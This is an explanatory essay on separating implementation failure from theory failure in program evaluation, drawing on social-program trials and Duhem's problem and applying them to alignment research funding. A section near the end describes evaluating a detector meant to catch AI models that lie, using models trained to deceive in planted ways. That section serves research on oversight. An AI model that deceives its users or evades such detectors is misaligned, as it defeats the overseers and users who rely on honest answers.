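Chris Hulleman and David Cordray combined dose and contrast in one number in their 2009 article "Moving from the Lab to the Field". They called it achieved relative strength, meaning the size of the treatment difference that a study actually produced, as opposed to the one its designers planned. The calculation is the same as for an ordinary effect size, except that it uses a measure of the treatment instead of the outcome:

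achieved relative strength = (mean for program group − mean for comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is pooled across the two groups. In an invented example, a clinic plans 12 sessions. Its patients attend 8 on average, comparison patients attend 2 similar sessions with their family doctors, and the standard deviation is 4. The index is (8 − 2) / 4 = 1.5. In a second town the clinic's patients also attend 8 sessions, but the family doctors there are more enthusiastic about dieting and the comparison patients attend 6, so the index falls to 0.5. Measured by clinic attendance alone, the dose is the same in both towns, two-thirds of the plan.

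If each session takes off half a kilo, the first study should find a difference of 3 kilos after six sessions, and the second a difference of 1 kilo after two. The sample a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the second study needs nine times as many patients to have the same chance of detecting its smaller difference. The second town could therefore easily produce a null result even if the sessions work.

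The index can be higher in one town than in another even when the expected weight loss is the same. Suppose a third town has the same averages as the second, 8 sessions against 6, but more regular attendance, with a standard deviation of only 1. Its index is 2.0, the highest of the three, although the expected weight loss is still 1 kilo. It is safer to report the raw difference next to the index.

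Real programs have several components, and the evaluator has to decide which to count. In 2012, Nelson, Cordray and colleagues set out a five-step procedure for measuring fidelity. The evaluator specifies how the program should work, chooses a measure for each component, checks that the measures are reliable and valid, combines them where that makes sense, and relates them to the outcomes. *Assessing Intervention Fidelity in Randomized Field Experiments (RFTs)*, from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes the project this work grew out of, which Cordray led at Vanderbilt University from 2006 to 2009. The project measured fidelity in the control group as well as the treatment group, and distinguished what staff delivered from what participants received.

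Hulleman and Cordray tried the index on an exercise meant to motivate students by having them write about how the material they were learning related to their own lives. The designers expected this to make the material seem more useful. The exercise raised motivation in the laboratory but had almost no effect in school classrooms, where the index was also much lower. To explain the drop, the researchers examined how often teachers gave the exercise and how well students responded to it.

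*Role of treatment fidelity*, Eisdorfer's review of a trial of an autism treatment, calls this common pattern an "implementation cliff", meaning that treatments generally do better in university clinics than in schools and community clinics. Weaker delivery may well be the cause in Hulleman and Cordray's case, but laboratories and classrooms also differ in their students, material and distractions. The index shows that the idea got a weaker test in the classrooms, but it can't show that the idea would have succeeded in a stronger one.

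In a later study, *Assessing intervention fidelity in a randomized field experiment*, Kosovich (2013) applied the index to a motivation experiment in an introductory psychology course. He found high fidelity in both treatment conditions but minimal effects on outcomes. That leaves two explanations, that the planned dose was too small or that the exercise doesn't do much. Kosovich suggested that future versions try more or stronger doses, and he may be right, since the effects were in line with earlier research. But an evaluator can recommend a bigger dose whenever a faithfully delivered program fails, so the recommendation is worth funding only if there is a separate reason to expect the effect to grow with the dose.

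### Does better delivery produce better results?

The largest body of evidence on this question is Durlak and DuPre's review of 542 programs, 483 covered through five earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) and 59 through individual studies. Among 59 mentoring programs, those that monitored their implementation had an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for the rest. Among 143 studies of drug prevention, effects were 0.34 larger where staff had implemented the program well. In 45 of the 59 individual studies, better implementation was associated with better results on at least half of the outcomes. Eight of the other 14 may have shown little association because implementation hardly varied within them.

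Durlak and DuPre cite a meta-analysis by Derzon and colleagues of 46 drug prevention programs, which had an average effect of only 0.02. In 21 of the 46, young people in the comparison group were using fewer drugs at the end than those in the program. Derzon and colleagues then used regression to estimate what the average effect would have been if staff had delivered every program consistently and intensively and the comparison groups had received no other drug prevention. The estimate was 0.24, which Durlak and DuPre describe as twelve times more effective.

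That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any benefit is a large multiple of 0.02. The 0.24 is also a projection, since nobody ran the 46 programs under those conditions. The adjustment relies on the factors that best predicted results at those same sites, which tends to exaggerate their influence.

The rest of the evidence has a similar problem, because the researchers mostly compared staff who happened to deliver well with staff who delivered badly. Teachers who follow a new course carefully may simply be better teachers, working in calmer schools. Patients who attend every session may be the ones most determined to lose weight. Staff may also stick with a program because they can see it working, so that good results lead to fidelity. And a team that monitors its implementation has probably taken care over other things too. Durlak and DuPre add that the studies with usable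 data on implementation represent at best a third of the outcome research on such programs.

*Looking More Deeply*, a study of a pilot program in reading and mathematics for second and third graders, shows how misleading the correlation between fidelity and outcomes can be. Students in high-fidelity classrooms outscored those in low-fidelity classrooms but generally did no better than matched control students. Students in low-fidelity classrooms did significantly worse than the controls. Without the controls, an evaluator might well have concluded that the program worked when teachers followed it. Perhaps the program does harm when carried out carelessly, or perhaps weaker teachers both departed from the program and taught less well. Either way, raising every classroom to high fidelity would have brought the pilot up to about the level of the controls.

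A low implementation score shows only that a program has not had a fair test. The correlation in Durlak and DuPre's review makes it plausible that better delivery would help an average program of the kinds they studied. To learn whether it would have helped a particular program, an evaluator needs an experiment on delivery, such as giving extra coaching to a random half of the staff.

### A checklist for research

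The same five measures apply to an alignment agenda, though the records are different. The clinic's patients correspond most closely to the AI models and tasks on which the team tries its method.

| Measure | Question for a research agenda | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | How much of the promised money, computing power ("compute") and staff time did the team receive, and when? | Payments, usage logs from the computing cluster and staff hours, by quarter |
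| Quality | Did the staff have the skills the plan called for, and did the tools work as specified? | Who did the work, compared with the proposal; tests of each tool on a case with a known answer |
| Fidelity | Did the team run the central experiment? | Code, settings and logs of the runs, with a dated list of changes to the plan |
| Reach | On which models and tasks did the team try the method, out of those to which the claim applies? | A list of every model and task tried, including abandoned ones |
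| Contrast | Were the baselines fair? | Time spent tuning each method, and the training the comparison model had already received |

To measure dose, a funder needs to know what arrived and when, because a pledge (such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute to its Superalignment team) is only a plan. The Vanderbilt project's distinction between delivery and receipt matters here, since a company may allocate compute to a team that can't use it, because other projects have priority or nobody has written the software to run on it. Compute that arrives in the last month of a two-year grant may match the promised total but come too late for most of the work. Staff time can also fall short of the plan, as when a senior researcher listed at half time in the proposal works on the project one afternoon a week.

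The quality of the work is the hardest thing to judge from outside, but tools can be tested. Before anyone trusts a failed search for deception in a model, the team should train a small model to deceive in a known way and check that the tool detects it. If it doesn't, finding nothing in other models is not evidence that they don't deceive. Engineers often discover such faults months later, after the agenda's reputation has suffered, so it's worth asking whether anyone reran the old experiments once the tool was fixed.

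The central experiment is the one whose failure would make the team doubt the idea. The other measures can look good even if the team never runs it. A team that received 90 percent of its money, used 100 percent of its planned staff time and never ran the central experiment would have an average score of 63 percent, which would be respectable in a social program. But the agenda's claim would not have been tested, which makes it a non-event in Charters and Jones's sense. The funder should therefore check first whether the team ran the central experiment, and look at the other scores only if it did.

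A baseline can be too weak or too strong. If researchers spend three months tuning their own method and an afternoon on the alternative, their method will look better than it is. A baseline that is too strong is easier to overlook. Suppose a team tests a technique for training models to be honest by comparing its model with a commercial one that was already trained for honesty by similar means. The comparison model has then received most of the treatment, like the patients in the second town who saw their family doctors six times, so a small difference between the two models is weak evidence about whether the technique works.

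These measurements depend on who keeps the records. Evaluators of social programs have usually relied on either staff reports of their own work or outside observers, and Durlak and DuPre found some evidence that observers' data correlate better with outcomes. In one study of drug prevention, how much of the program teachers said they taught was related to none of the three outcomes, while how much observers recorded was related to all three. A grant report is a self-report. Logs and code are closer to observation, and a funder can ask for them without suspecting anyone of dishonesty.

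### What a research team can be faithful to

Social programs usually come with a manual, and fidelity means following it. Research projects have no such manual. A proposal describes the experiments that seemed worth doing before the work began, and a good team will drop some of them after the first surprising result. A team that followed its three-year plan exactly would score perfectly on fidelity, but it would probably deserve to lose its funding for not adjusting to what it learned.

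Only three of the 59 studies measured adaptation, meaning changes that staff made to the program, and all three found that it improved results. Durlak and DuPre still ask whether a change affects the program's core components, the parts that are supposed to produce the effect. For cultural adaptations, they cite a distinction between surface changes, such as translating the materials, and deep changes to how the program addresses people's circumstances and beliefs.

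Fidelity can be judged similarly in research, by whether the work keeps the agenda's central claim and the kind of evidence that would count against it. Swapping one dataset for another, or a larger model for a smaller one, usually doesn't change the claim. Replacing "this method makes models honest" with "this method makes models' answers more consistent" does change it, however sensible the reason, and leaves the original idea untested. Teams often make such changes gradually, so the best record is a short log with the date of each change, the reason, and whether a failure of the new experiment would still count against the original claim. People who reconstruct the changes afterwards tend to remember them as more deliberate than they were.

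### Set the threshold in advance

*Does Your Implementation Fit Your Theory of Change?* observes that in nearly any field, most evaluation findings, and sometimes all the major ones, concern implementation. A departure from the plan is therefore not enough to show that implementation, rather than theory, failed. Evaluators need to judge whether the program was delivered well enough to test the idea, and the funder and the team have to agree on what that means before they see the results. Afterwards, the team will want a high standard, because the idea can't be blamed if delivery fell short of it, and a critic will want a low one.

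Perfect implementation is too high a standard for testing a program. Durlak and DuPre report that programs have often obtained good results with implementation around 60 percent, that few studies have exceeded 80 percent, and that none has documented 100 percent for all its staff. If an agenda's supporters accept only complete delivery as a test, no disappointing result can count against it.

Sixty percent implementation is a rough level at which some programs have worked, and one research group has used it as a cut-off, but the threshold varies with the people and the result. In one school reform, high-risk students gained almost nothing at intermediate levels of implementation, but 0.50 to 0.75 standard deviations at high levels. In a large evaluation of health education, pupils' knowledge improved after about 15 hours of teaching and their behaviour after about 35, and the largest gains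 were not stable until after 50. An evaluator who measured results after 20 hours would have found that pupils knew more but behaved the same, and could have blamed the theory that knowledge changes behaviour.

It is better to calculate the required difference in attendance from the effect the theory predicts. The clinic's designers predict half a kilo per session. If the study can reliably detect a difference of 2 kilos, the clinic's patients must attend at least 4 more sessions than the comparison group for a null result to count as evidence against the theory. The difference is 6 sessions in the first town, which is enough, and 2 in the second, which is not. The evaluator can determine this before weighing anyone.

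The same reasoning applies to a research project. The trial of an oversight method with human judges needed 500 questions on each side to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points. If the budget shrinks and the team manages only 120 on each side, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 18 points, so the trial would probably miss a real gain of 10. Even if the team ran the trial well, the shortfall in dose would cause a measurement failure, and a null result should not count against the method.

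For an agenda, the threshold can be a single paragraph in the grant agreement. It lists the central experiment, the smallest model and amount of data on which the team would accept a negative result, the test that each tool must pass first, and the date by which all of these should be in place. The date should allow for a slow start. Durlak and DuPre cite recommendations to wait at least one year before evaluating a new program and at least three before evaluating a major school reform. Someone outside the team should judge whether the agenda met the threshold, ideally without knowing the experiment's result.

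Horowitz et al. (2018), in *Teachers can do it*, gave eighth-grade teachers two days of training in classroom activities about pupils' future identities. They then asked whether the teachers' delivery met fidelity standards and, separately, whether more fidelity made any difference. If delivery meets the standards but more fidelity makes no difference, the instructions the teachers followed may not contain whatever makes the program work.

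## Find the link that broke

Delivery records cover only the first link of the causal chain. To find where the chain broke, an evaluator needs to know whether staff delivered the program, whether the intermediate variable changed, and whether the outcome changed. The evaluator has to judge both changes against a comparison group, because people also lose weight, learn to read and find jobs without a program.

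| Delivered? | Variable moved? | Outcome moved? | What the pattern supports | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Implementation failure: nobody has tested the idea | The idea may be wrong as well |
| Yes | No | No | Too small a dose, the wrong activities or a faulty instrument | Records that count sessions and miss who attended |
| Yes | Yes | No | Theory failure between the variable and the outcome | The variable moved too little, or the outcome needs more time or a larger sample |
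| Yes | No | Yes | The program works by a route its designers did not expect | A measure too crude to register the change in the variable |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The theory, so far | The outcome may have come by another route |
| No | Either | Yes | Something other than the program caused the result | Records that understate delivery, or a badly matched comparison group |

The third row is the clearest case for theory failure, but only if the trial was large enough to detect the expected effect. Suppose, as before, that each kilo lost cuts a patient's yearly risk of heart disease by 0.1 of a percentage point, and that the obesity clinic's patients lose 1 kilo more than the comparison group. If 1 percent of people like them develop heart disease each year, a one-year trial would need about 155,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A trial with 500 patients might find that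 the clinic's patients lost more weight but had just as much heart disease as the comparison group. That result fits the third row, but the trial has hardly tested the medical claim.

Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups comparable, so the evaluator can trust the program's measured effects on weight and heart disease. But it doesn't establish whether losing weight prevented heart disease, because patients who lost a lot of weight may differ in other ways from those who lost little. If they were also more likely to have stopped smoking, for example, weight loss would be correlated with healthier hearts even if weight had no effect.

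Evaluators who conclude that a program's theory failed should also name the link that failed, since few program theories are entirely correct. Birckmayer and Weiss examined six published evaluations that had tested a program's theory step by step, and the original theory wasn't completely right in any of them. Some of those evaluations were still useful, for instance because they identified components that the program didn't need.

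### Good delivery and no result: sanitation and child growth

Children in poor rural areas are often short for their age, and observational studies have found less of this stunting in places where most people have a toilet. One proposed explanation is that germs from faeces keep a child's gut inflamed, so it absorbs food badly. If so, clean water, better latrines and handwashing, together known as WASH, should help children grow.

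Luby, Rahman and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea*, tested this in the WASH Benefits trial in rural Bangladesh. They enrolled 5,551 pregnant women in 720 clusters of neighbouring households and randomly assigned each cluster to a control group or one of six interventions. Local women visited the intervention households at least weekly for the first six months, and at least fortnightly after that, to bring supplies and encourage people to use them. Two years later, the length of children in the control group averaged 1.79 standard deviations below the international norm for their age.

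| Group | Sign of use in year 2 (control group) | Children with diarrhoea in the past week | Length score compared with control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | | 5.7% | |
| Water treatment | Chlorine in stored water: 84% (not measured) | 4.9% | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) |
| Sanitation | Latrine with water seal: 97% (31%) | 3.5% | −0.02 (−0.14 to 0.09) |
| Handwashing | Soap at washing place: 92% (28%) | 3.5% | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.04) |
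| All three | 81%, 97% and 90% on the same signs | 3.9% | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| Nutrition | Supplement sachets eaten: 94% (not supplied) | 3.5% | 0.25 (0.15 to 0.36) |

The sixth intervention combined all three WASH measures with the nutrition package. Children who received it were 0.13 above the control group, so WASH added nothing to the effect of the supplements and feeding advice alone.

The trial rules out the most common excuses for a null result. People used what they received, and the contrast with the control group was wide. The sample was large enough, since Luby and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.15, and the upper end of the interval for all three measures together is 0.13. The nutrition group shows that two years was long enough for a difference in growth to appear and that the researchers could measure it. An evaluator who can afford one extra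 group should consider giving it something already known to work, because a null result is much easier to believe when the same instruments have detected an effect in another group.

SHINE, the Zimbabwean trial described by Humphrey, Mbuya and colleagues (2018) in *Independent and combined effects of improved water, sanitation, and hygiene*, had a similar design. It enrolled 5,280 pregnant women in two rural districts. WASH households received a latrine, two handwashing stations, soap, chlorine and a play space that kept infants away from livestock and soil. A later follow-up, *Growth, physical, and cognitive function in children who are born HIV-free*, reports that better infant feeding improved growth at 18 months and WASH had no effect. Community health workers made the home visits, and *School-age growth and development following infant feeding and/or water, sanitation, and hygiene* describes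 supervision to check that they followed the plan.

So staff clearly delivered WASH and the children did not grow taller, which answers the first and last questions. It is harder to tell whether the intermediate variable changed. In Bangladesh, reported diarrhoea fell by more than a third in the sanitation and handwashing groups, which suggests that children were swallowing fewer germs. But mothers reported the diarrhoea, and they knew what they had received. Luby and colleagues checked for biased reporting by also asking about bruises and scrapes, which latrines and soap should not prevent, and found no difference between groups. That is reassuring, but diarrhoea fell just as far in the nutrition group, which received neither latrines nor soap. Better-fed children may resist infection, or regular visits may change how mothers behave or answer. A sister trial in rural Kenya, whose report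 is also called *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea*, could separate these explanations because it had a second control group whose households received visits only to measure the children's arms.

Even if the fall in diarrhoea was real, the growth theory mostly concerned lasting gut inflammation, which can occur without diarrhoea. Defenders of the theory can therefore reply that the interventions were too weak to clean up a child's surroundings. In Bangladesh the project gave soap and chlorine to one household in each family compound and left neighbouring compounds as they were. Conditions were also better than expected. About nine in ten households already used a latrine with a concrete slab, and diarrhoea in the control group was 5.7 percent, when the researchers had planned for 10.

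The reply has some force, but people did use the latrines and soap, so it now amounts to the claim that even faithful use leaves too much contamination for children to grow normally. Researchers can test this claim by measuring germs on children's hands, in the soil where they play and in their stools, and by stating in advance how far contamination must fall before growth should improve.

A health ministry can conclude that household WASH packages of this kind do not make children grow taller, and that delivering them better is unlikely to help. That is a theory failure for the program. The trials are weaker evidence against the broader biological claim that faecal germs stunt children, because they tested it only to the extent that they reduced the germs.

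### The same contract under two employers

Varying the people who deliver a program can isolate their contribution, which measuring delivery cannot do. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) did this in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* with contract teachers, whom schools hire on fixed terms for less than a civil servant's pay. Schools can decline to renew the contracts, which should give these teachers a reason to work harder. Trials in several countries had found that they raised test scores at low cost, and the Kenyan government planned to hire them nationwide.

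The researchers randomly assigned 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces to three groups of 64. One group received no extra teacher. Each school in the second group received a contract teacher under the Ministry of Education, and each school in the third received one under World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity. The timing and rules were identical, and the same team tested pupils in every group.

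An extra teacher raised scores by about 0.18 standard deviations when World Vision ran the program, but the effect was significantly smaller and indistinguishable from zero when the ministry ran it.

Ordinary measures of delivery would not have predicted this. At some point, 88 percent of the ministry's schools and 86 percent of World Vision's filled the post. The ministry's teachers were in place for an average of 11.6 of the 17 months, against 13.0 for World Vision's. Class sizes were nearly the same, and so was the share of teachers who stayed in the grade they were hired for. An evaluator who saw only the ministry's schools would have found reasonable delivery and no effect, and might well have concluded that hiring contract teachers doesn't work in Kenya.

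The difference probably lay in what the teachers believed about their contracts. In October 2010, four months after the experiment began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union had organised against the plan, demanding permanent jobs and union wages, and in September 2011 the government made the 18,000 permanent. The teachers in the experiment were not formally part of that deal, but Bold and colleagues think those working for the ministry stopped believing their jobs depended on performance. The researchers' surveys and the pattern of results across schools fit this account. The ministry also made fewer monitoring visits and paid salaries later, but only the late salaries were associated with significantly weaker gains. The researchers describe their findings on the cause as tentative.

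This case has elements of both kinds of failure. Late pay and few visits are implementation failures. But the scheme also assumed that a government employer could credibly threaten not to renew a contract, and a strong union made that assumption doubtful, which is closer to a theory failure. The experiment does rule out the simplest theory failure, that the contract could never work, because the same contract worked in comparable schools under a different employer.

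The design has weaknesses too. By chance, the ministry's schools had higher test scores than World Vision's before the program started. The gap was not statistically significant, but the estimated effect for the ministry depends on whether the analysis adjusts for it. Changing the employer also changes many other things, including pay arrangements, supervision and politics, so the design can show that the employer matters but not why.

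Bold and colleagues also varied the contract terms. Pupils gained most, about 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers earned the higher of two salaries and the researchers had trained the school's management committee to oversee the teachers. Only 16 schools had that combination, so the figure is rough. The ministry got its best results when officials hired the teachers, while World Vision got its best results when schools hired them. The government did not adopt the more successful features in the national scheme.

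### A pilot that worked and a scale-up that didn't

Many farm labourers in northern Bangladesh go hungry in the weeks before the main harvest, when there is little work and food is expensive. Some travel to find work elsewhere, but others can't afford the trip. In 2008, researchers offered households small loans or grants to cover a bus fare and a few days of food. VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017) reports that the share of households that sent someone away to work rose from 36 percent to 58 percent, and that people in households with an offer ate 550 to 700 more calories a day. A larger trial in 2014 found that migration increased by about 25 percentage points where 14 percent of a village's eligible households had an offer, and by about 40 points where 70 percent did.

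Evidence Action, a charity that expands promising programs, turned the loans into a scheme called No Lean Season. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, named it a top charity in late 2017. According to WJCT (2019), an American public radio station, Evidence Action raised $11 million to reach 160,000 households.

In the two pilot districts, the estimated effect of the 2017 expansion on migration was 4 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2018, after changes to the program, the effect was 12 points in those districts and roughly zero in the region's six others. These figures come from *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023), a draft marked preliminary.

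According to the lender's own records, about 41 percent of eligible households took a loan and then sent someone to work elsewhere in both 2008 and 2018. Anyone checking delivery from those records would have concluded that the 2018 program was as good as the pilot.

The records could not show who would have travelled anyway. Mitchell and colleagues divide households into regular migrants, who travel with or without a loan; never-migrants, who stay home regardless; and induced migrants, who travel only if they get a loan. Nearly all the benefit goes to induced migrants. In 2008 the offers increased migration by 22 percentage points, so of the 41 households in every hundred that borrowed and travelled, roughly 19 would have gone anyway. If 41 in every hundred also borrowed and travelled in the pilot districts in 2018, about 29 of them would have gone anyway.

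The researchers blame what they call delegation risk. In the 2008 pilot, the evaluation team contacted every household. At scale, a local microfinance organisation hired two loan officers per branch and let them decide whom to revisit and encourage. In 2017, 85 percent of officers said they had a target for the number of loans, most hit it almost exactly, and lending stopped at about 40,000 loans. In 2018 the organisation dropped the targets, and lending rose to nearly 90,000 loans. But officers who made few loans were still unlikely to keep their jobs. The easiest way to place a loan is to offer it to someone who is already planning to leave. Managers can't penalise this, because nobody can tell whether a particular borrower would have left without the loan.

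To test this explanation, Mitchell and colleagues asked households in the 2018 program whether anyone had offered them a loan. Only about half remembered an offer. Households that had migrated before and had more adult men were the most likely to remember one, and the same traits predicted who would travel without a loan. The researchers then estimated from the 2018 results how much attention officers had given each type of household. Among people willing to borrow, regular migrants received nearly twice as much as induced migrants.

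The researchers also checked some rival explanations. If anything, slightly more people migrated from villages that received no loans but were surrounded by villages that did, whereas fewer should have migrated if thousands of extra workers had crowded the job market. The population had grown richer since 2008, but reweighting the pilot's results to match the 2018 population barely changed the predicted effect, from 22.6 to 21.9 points. Rain is harder to rule out, because the 2008 season was unusually dry and 2017 brought historic floods, so the pilot includes few villages with weather like that of the expansion.

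The delegation story is plausible but not proven. People who were already planning a trip may remember an offer better. The calculation of officers' attention assumes that induced migrants were as common in 2018 as in 2008, so if there were fewer of them, the calculation would wrongly attribute the shortfall to the officers. The new districts are also a problem for the story, because households there remembered offers about as often as those in the old districts, yet the loans had no effect. The researchers treat this as a separate problem of geography. An earlier draft, *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022), estimated that geography explained at most a third of the decline.

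No Lean Season does not fit neatly into either category. The loan was the same at every stage, so fidelity was high. The main failure in the old districts was in reach, specifically in who got the attention. Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) make a related point in *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*, where they argue that the administration a large project needs can limit its effect even when the service hardly changes. This diagnosis does not undermine the pilot's basic finding that some families benefit when a loan lets them travel.

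Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* explains that the charity suspected implementation problems in 2017 and ran the 2018 trial to find out whether those or the underlying mechanism were to blame. Before the researchers had finished collecting data, the charity learned of bribery allegations against its local partner and ended its contract with the partner. An independent investigation could not corroborate the allegations. Rebuilding the program with a new partner would have taken one to two years, so Evidence Action closed it, but said it was not claiming that the loans don't work. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* gives the same reasons for the closure.

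### How drug developers check the middle step

In these programs the most informative measurement was usually one of the least direct, such as a mother's report of diarrhoea or a farmer's memory of an offer. Drug developers are often better placed, because they can test a drug's effect on the body separately from its effect on the disease. A typical drug has to reach the right tissue, bind to its target (usually a protein) and change what the target does. The theory is that this change will help the patient. If the drug never reaches the tissue and patients don't improve, the trial has not tested the theory.

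In 2012 Paul Morgan and colleagues at Pfizer published "Can the flow of medicines be improved?", a review of 44 of the company's drug programs that had reached a decision point in Phase II between 2005 and 2009. Phase II is when a company usually first tests whether a drug helps patients. The reviewers looked for evidence that each drug reached its site of action, bound to its target and had the intended biological effect. In 43 percent of cases they could not conclude that the company had adequately tested the mechanism. Programs with evidence on all three points were more likely to advance to the next phase.

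Pfizer was reviewing its own projects, and the programs with good evidence on all three points may also have targeted better-understood diseases, so the evidence alone may not explain their success. The 43 percent is still striking, given that drug companies have precise instruments and a strong financial motive to use them. When one of these drugs failed, Pfizer could not tell whether to abandon the target or make a better drug for it. Funders of social programs and research agendas usually have less information.

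### How to build a discriminating test

When existing records don't show where the fault is, someone has to run a new study for which theory failure and implementation failure predict different results. Giving the same team more money to repeat the same experiment usually won't settle the question, because a second failure could mean that the idea is wrong or that the team is still carrying it out badly. It helps to write down beforehand what each explanation predicts and, if the predictions match, to choose another study.

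Suppose a lab funds research on catching AI models that deceive their users. A detector uses a model's internal activity to estimate how likely the model is to be lying. A decision rule then uses that score to block an answer or let it through. The system performs poorly. To find out why, the lab could implement the idea as close to ideally as possible on a small case, replace one component with a perfect one, or have someone else implement it.

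To idealize the implementation, the team picks the smallest model for which the idea should hold, trains it to lie in known ways, and spends far more compute and staff time per answer than would be practical in any product. If the system still misses most of the lies, poor execution is a weak explanation. If it catches them, the idea can work, and the original trouble probably came from scale or resources.

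The small case may be easier than the real one. In Bangladesh, the pilot reached every household intensively, which was one of the things the expansion could not copy. A small model trained to lie on command may lie more crudely than a large model that learned to lie by itself. A success therefore shows only that the idea can work. A failure is more informative, provided the team agreed beforehand that the small model was a fair test. Otherwise, the idea's supporters can dismiss the result by calling the model a toy.

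The researchers can **substitute a perfect component** for the one they doubt and see whether the rest of the system then works. Because they planted the lies themselves, they can give the decision rule the correct answers in place of the detector's scores. If the original system blocked 55 of 100 lies and now blocks 97, the detector was the problem. If it now blocks only 60, the rest of the design fails even with perfect detection, and years of work on better detectors would have been wasted. The equivalent for the obesity clinic is to study patients who lose a great deal of weight through surgery, which tests the medical claim without relying on the sessions.

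A result in between, such as 75, means that both parts are at fault. The team can then make the answer key wrong 5 percent of the time, then 10, then 20, to find out how accurate a detector has to be for the whole system to be useful. If the system needs 99.9 percent accuracy and the best detector reaches 80, the agenda has a serious problem even though no single experiment has refuted it. This test is often the cheapest of the three because nobody has to solve the hard part first. It shows what a perfect part would do, but not whether anyone can build one.

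The lab varies the implementer by giving a second team, with no stake in the idea, the same written instructions, models and budget. Someone outside both teams withholds a set of planted lies from them and scores both systems on it. If the second team succeeds where the first failed, the idea is sound and the first team's execution was at fault, much as World Vision's schools showed that contract teachers could work in Kenya.

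If both teams fail, the idea looks worse, but they may have shared a flaw, such as the same faulty software or bad instructions, so it is best for the second team to write its own code where it can. If only the originators succeed, they may have skills that the instructions leave out, or they may have tuned their system to its test cases without noticing. The lab can check by having the second team run the originators' finished system on new cases. If it still works, the second team was missing something about how to build it, which the originators should be able to write down or teach. If it stops working, the original success probably came from how the originators tested it.

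## Work out how far the failure counts against the theory

A test that can tell theory failure from implementation failure takes time and money, and a funder often has to form an opinion before anyone has run one. Even after a good test, a theory's supporters can usually find some other assumption to blame. A funder can still estimate how much the failure lowers the probability that the theory is right. The estimate requires a few rough probabilities and depends heavily on what the funder knows about how the program was delivered.

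### Why a failure refutes only the pair

A program's theory predicts success only if somebody carries the program out adequately. When the program fails, the natural conclusion is that either the theory is wrong or the implementation was inadequate, and logic alone doesn't show which.

Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. He pointed out that physicists always need other beliefs, such as beliefs about how their instruments work, to get a prediction out of a theory. If the prediction fails, they learn that there is an error in the theory or in those other beliefs. But "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us", Duhem wrote of such an experiment (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

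Duhem concluded that no single experiment can settle a dispute between two theories. His example was Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and in water. Physicists who thought that light was a stream of particles expected it to travel faster in water, but Foucault found that it travels slower. Duhem thought these physicists could have kept their theory by changing another assumption, such as how water acts on the particles, if they had considered it worth the trouble.

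Changing another assumption is sometimes the right response. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and nobody explained the orbit satisfactorily until Einstein's general relativity. It would have been hard to tell beforehand which of the two proposals would work.

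The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that people could keep any belief, whatever happened, if they changed enough of their other beliefs. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that being logically possible doesn't make something reasonable. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, make a similar point by separating two forms of the problem. In the logical form, people know only that the prediction failed. In the epistemic form, they also have information that can justify suspecting one assumption more than another. A funder with delivery records faces the epistemic form, which people can often solve.

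### A worked example

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 0.40 chance that a program's theory is right and a 0.50 chance that the implementation was adequate, and that neither affects the other. If both hold, the program has a 0.80 chance of success. Otherwise it has a 0.05 chance, because a program occasionally succeeds by luck. These figures are invented.

| | Programs | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
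| Theory right, implementation adequate | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Theory right, implementation inadequate | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Theory wrong, implementation adequate | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| Theory wrong, implementation inadequate | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

If the funder knows only that the program failed, the program is one of the 800 in the last column. The theory is right in 40 + 190 = 230 of those, so the chance that it is right drops from 0.40 to 230 / 800, or about 0.29.

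If the funder also knows that the implementation was adequate, the program is one of 40 + 285 = 325 failures, and the theory is right in 40 of them, or about 0.12. If the implementation was inadequate, the program is one of 190 + 285 = 475 failures, and the theory is right in 190, or 0.40. In that case the failure is no evidence about the theory, because under these assumptions a badly implemented program fails 95 percent of the time whether its theory is right or wrong.

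Funders are rarely certain about implementation. A funder who has read the records and is 90 percent confident that delivery was adequate should end with a probability of about 0.16 that the theory is right, compared with about 0.36 for a funder who is only 20 percent confident.

People who disagree about the starting figure of 0.40 can still agree on how far the failure should move them. The odds on a theory are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A failure with adequate implementation divides those odds by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, whatever they were before. Knowing only that the program failed divides them by about 1.65. So after a well-implemented failure, a supporter who started at 0.80 should drop to 0.46, and a sceptic who started at 0.10 should drop to 0.02. A supporter who stays at 0.80 is either ignoring the result or disputing one of the other figures.

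The 0.80 chance of success when the idea is right and the team does everything well is the figure most worth disputing, because it is too high for much research. Suppose an ambitious agenda has only a 0.30 chance of producing its result within the grant under those conditions. A well-implemented failure then lowers the probability that the theory is right from 0.40 to just 0.33. A funder who backs a long shot should therefore settle this figure before the work starts. Otherwise the team can lower it afterwards until the failure hardly counts against the theory.

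### What the other theories predicted

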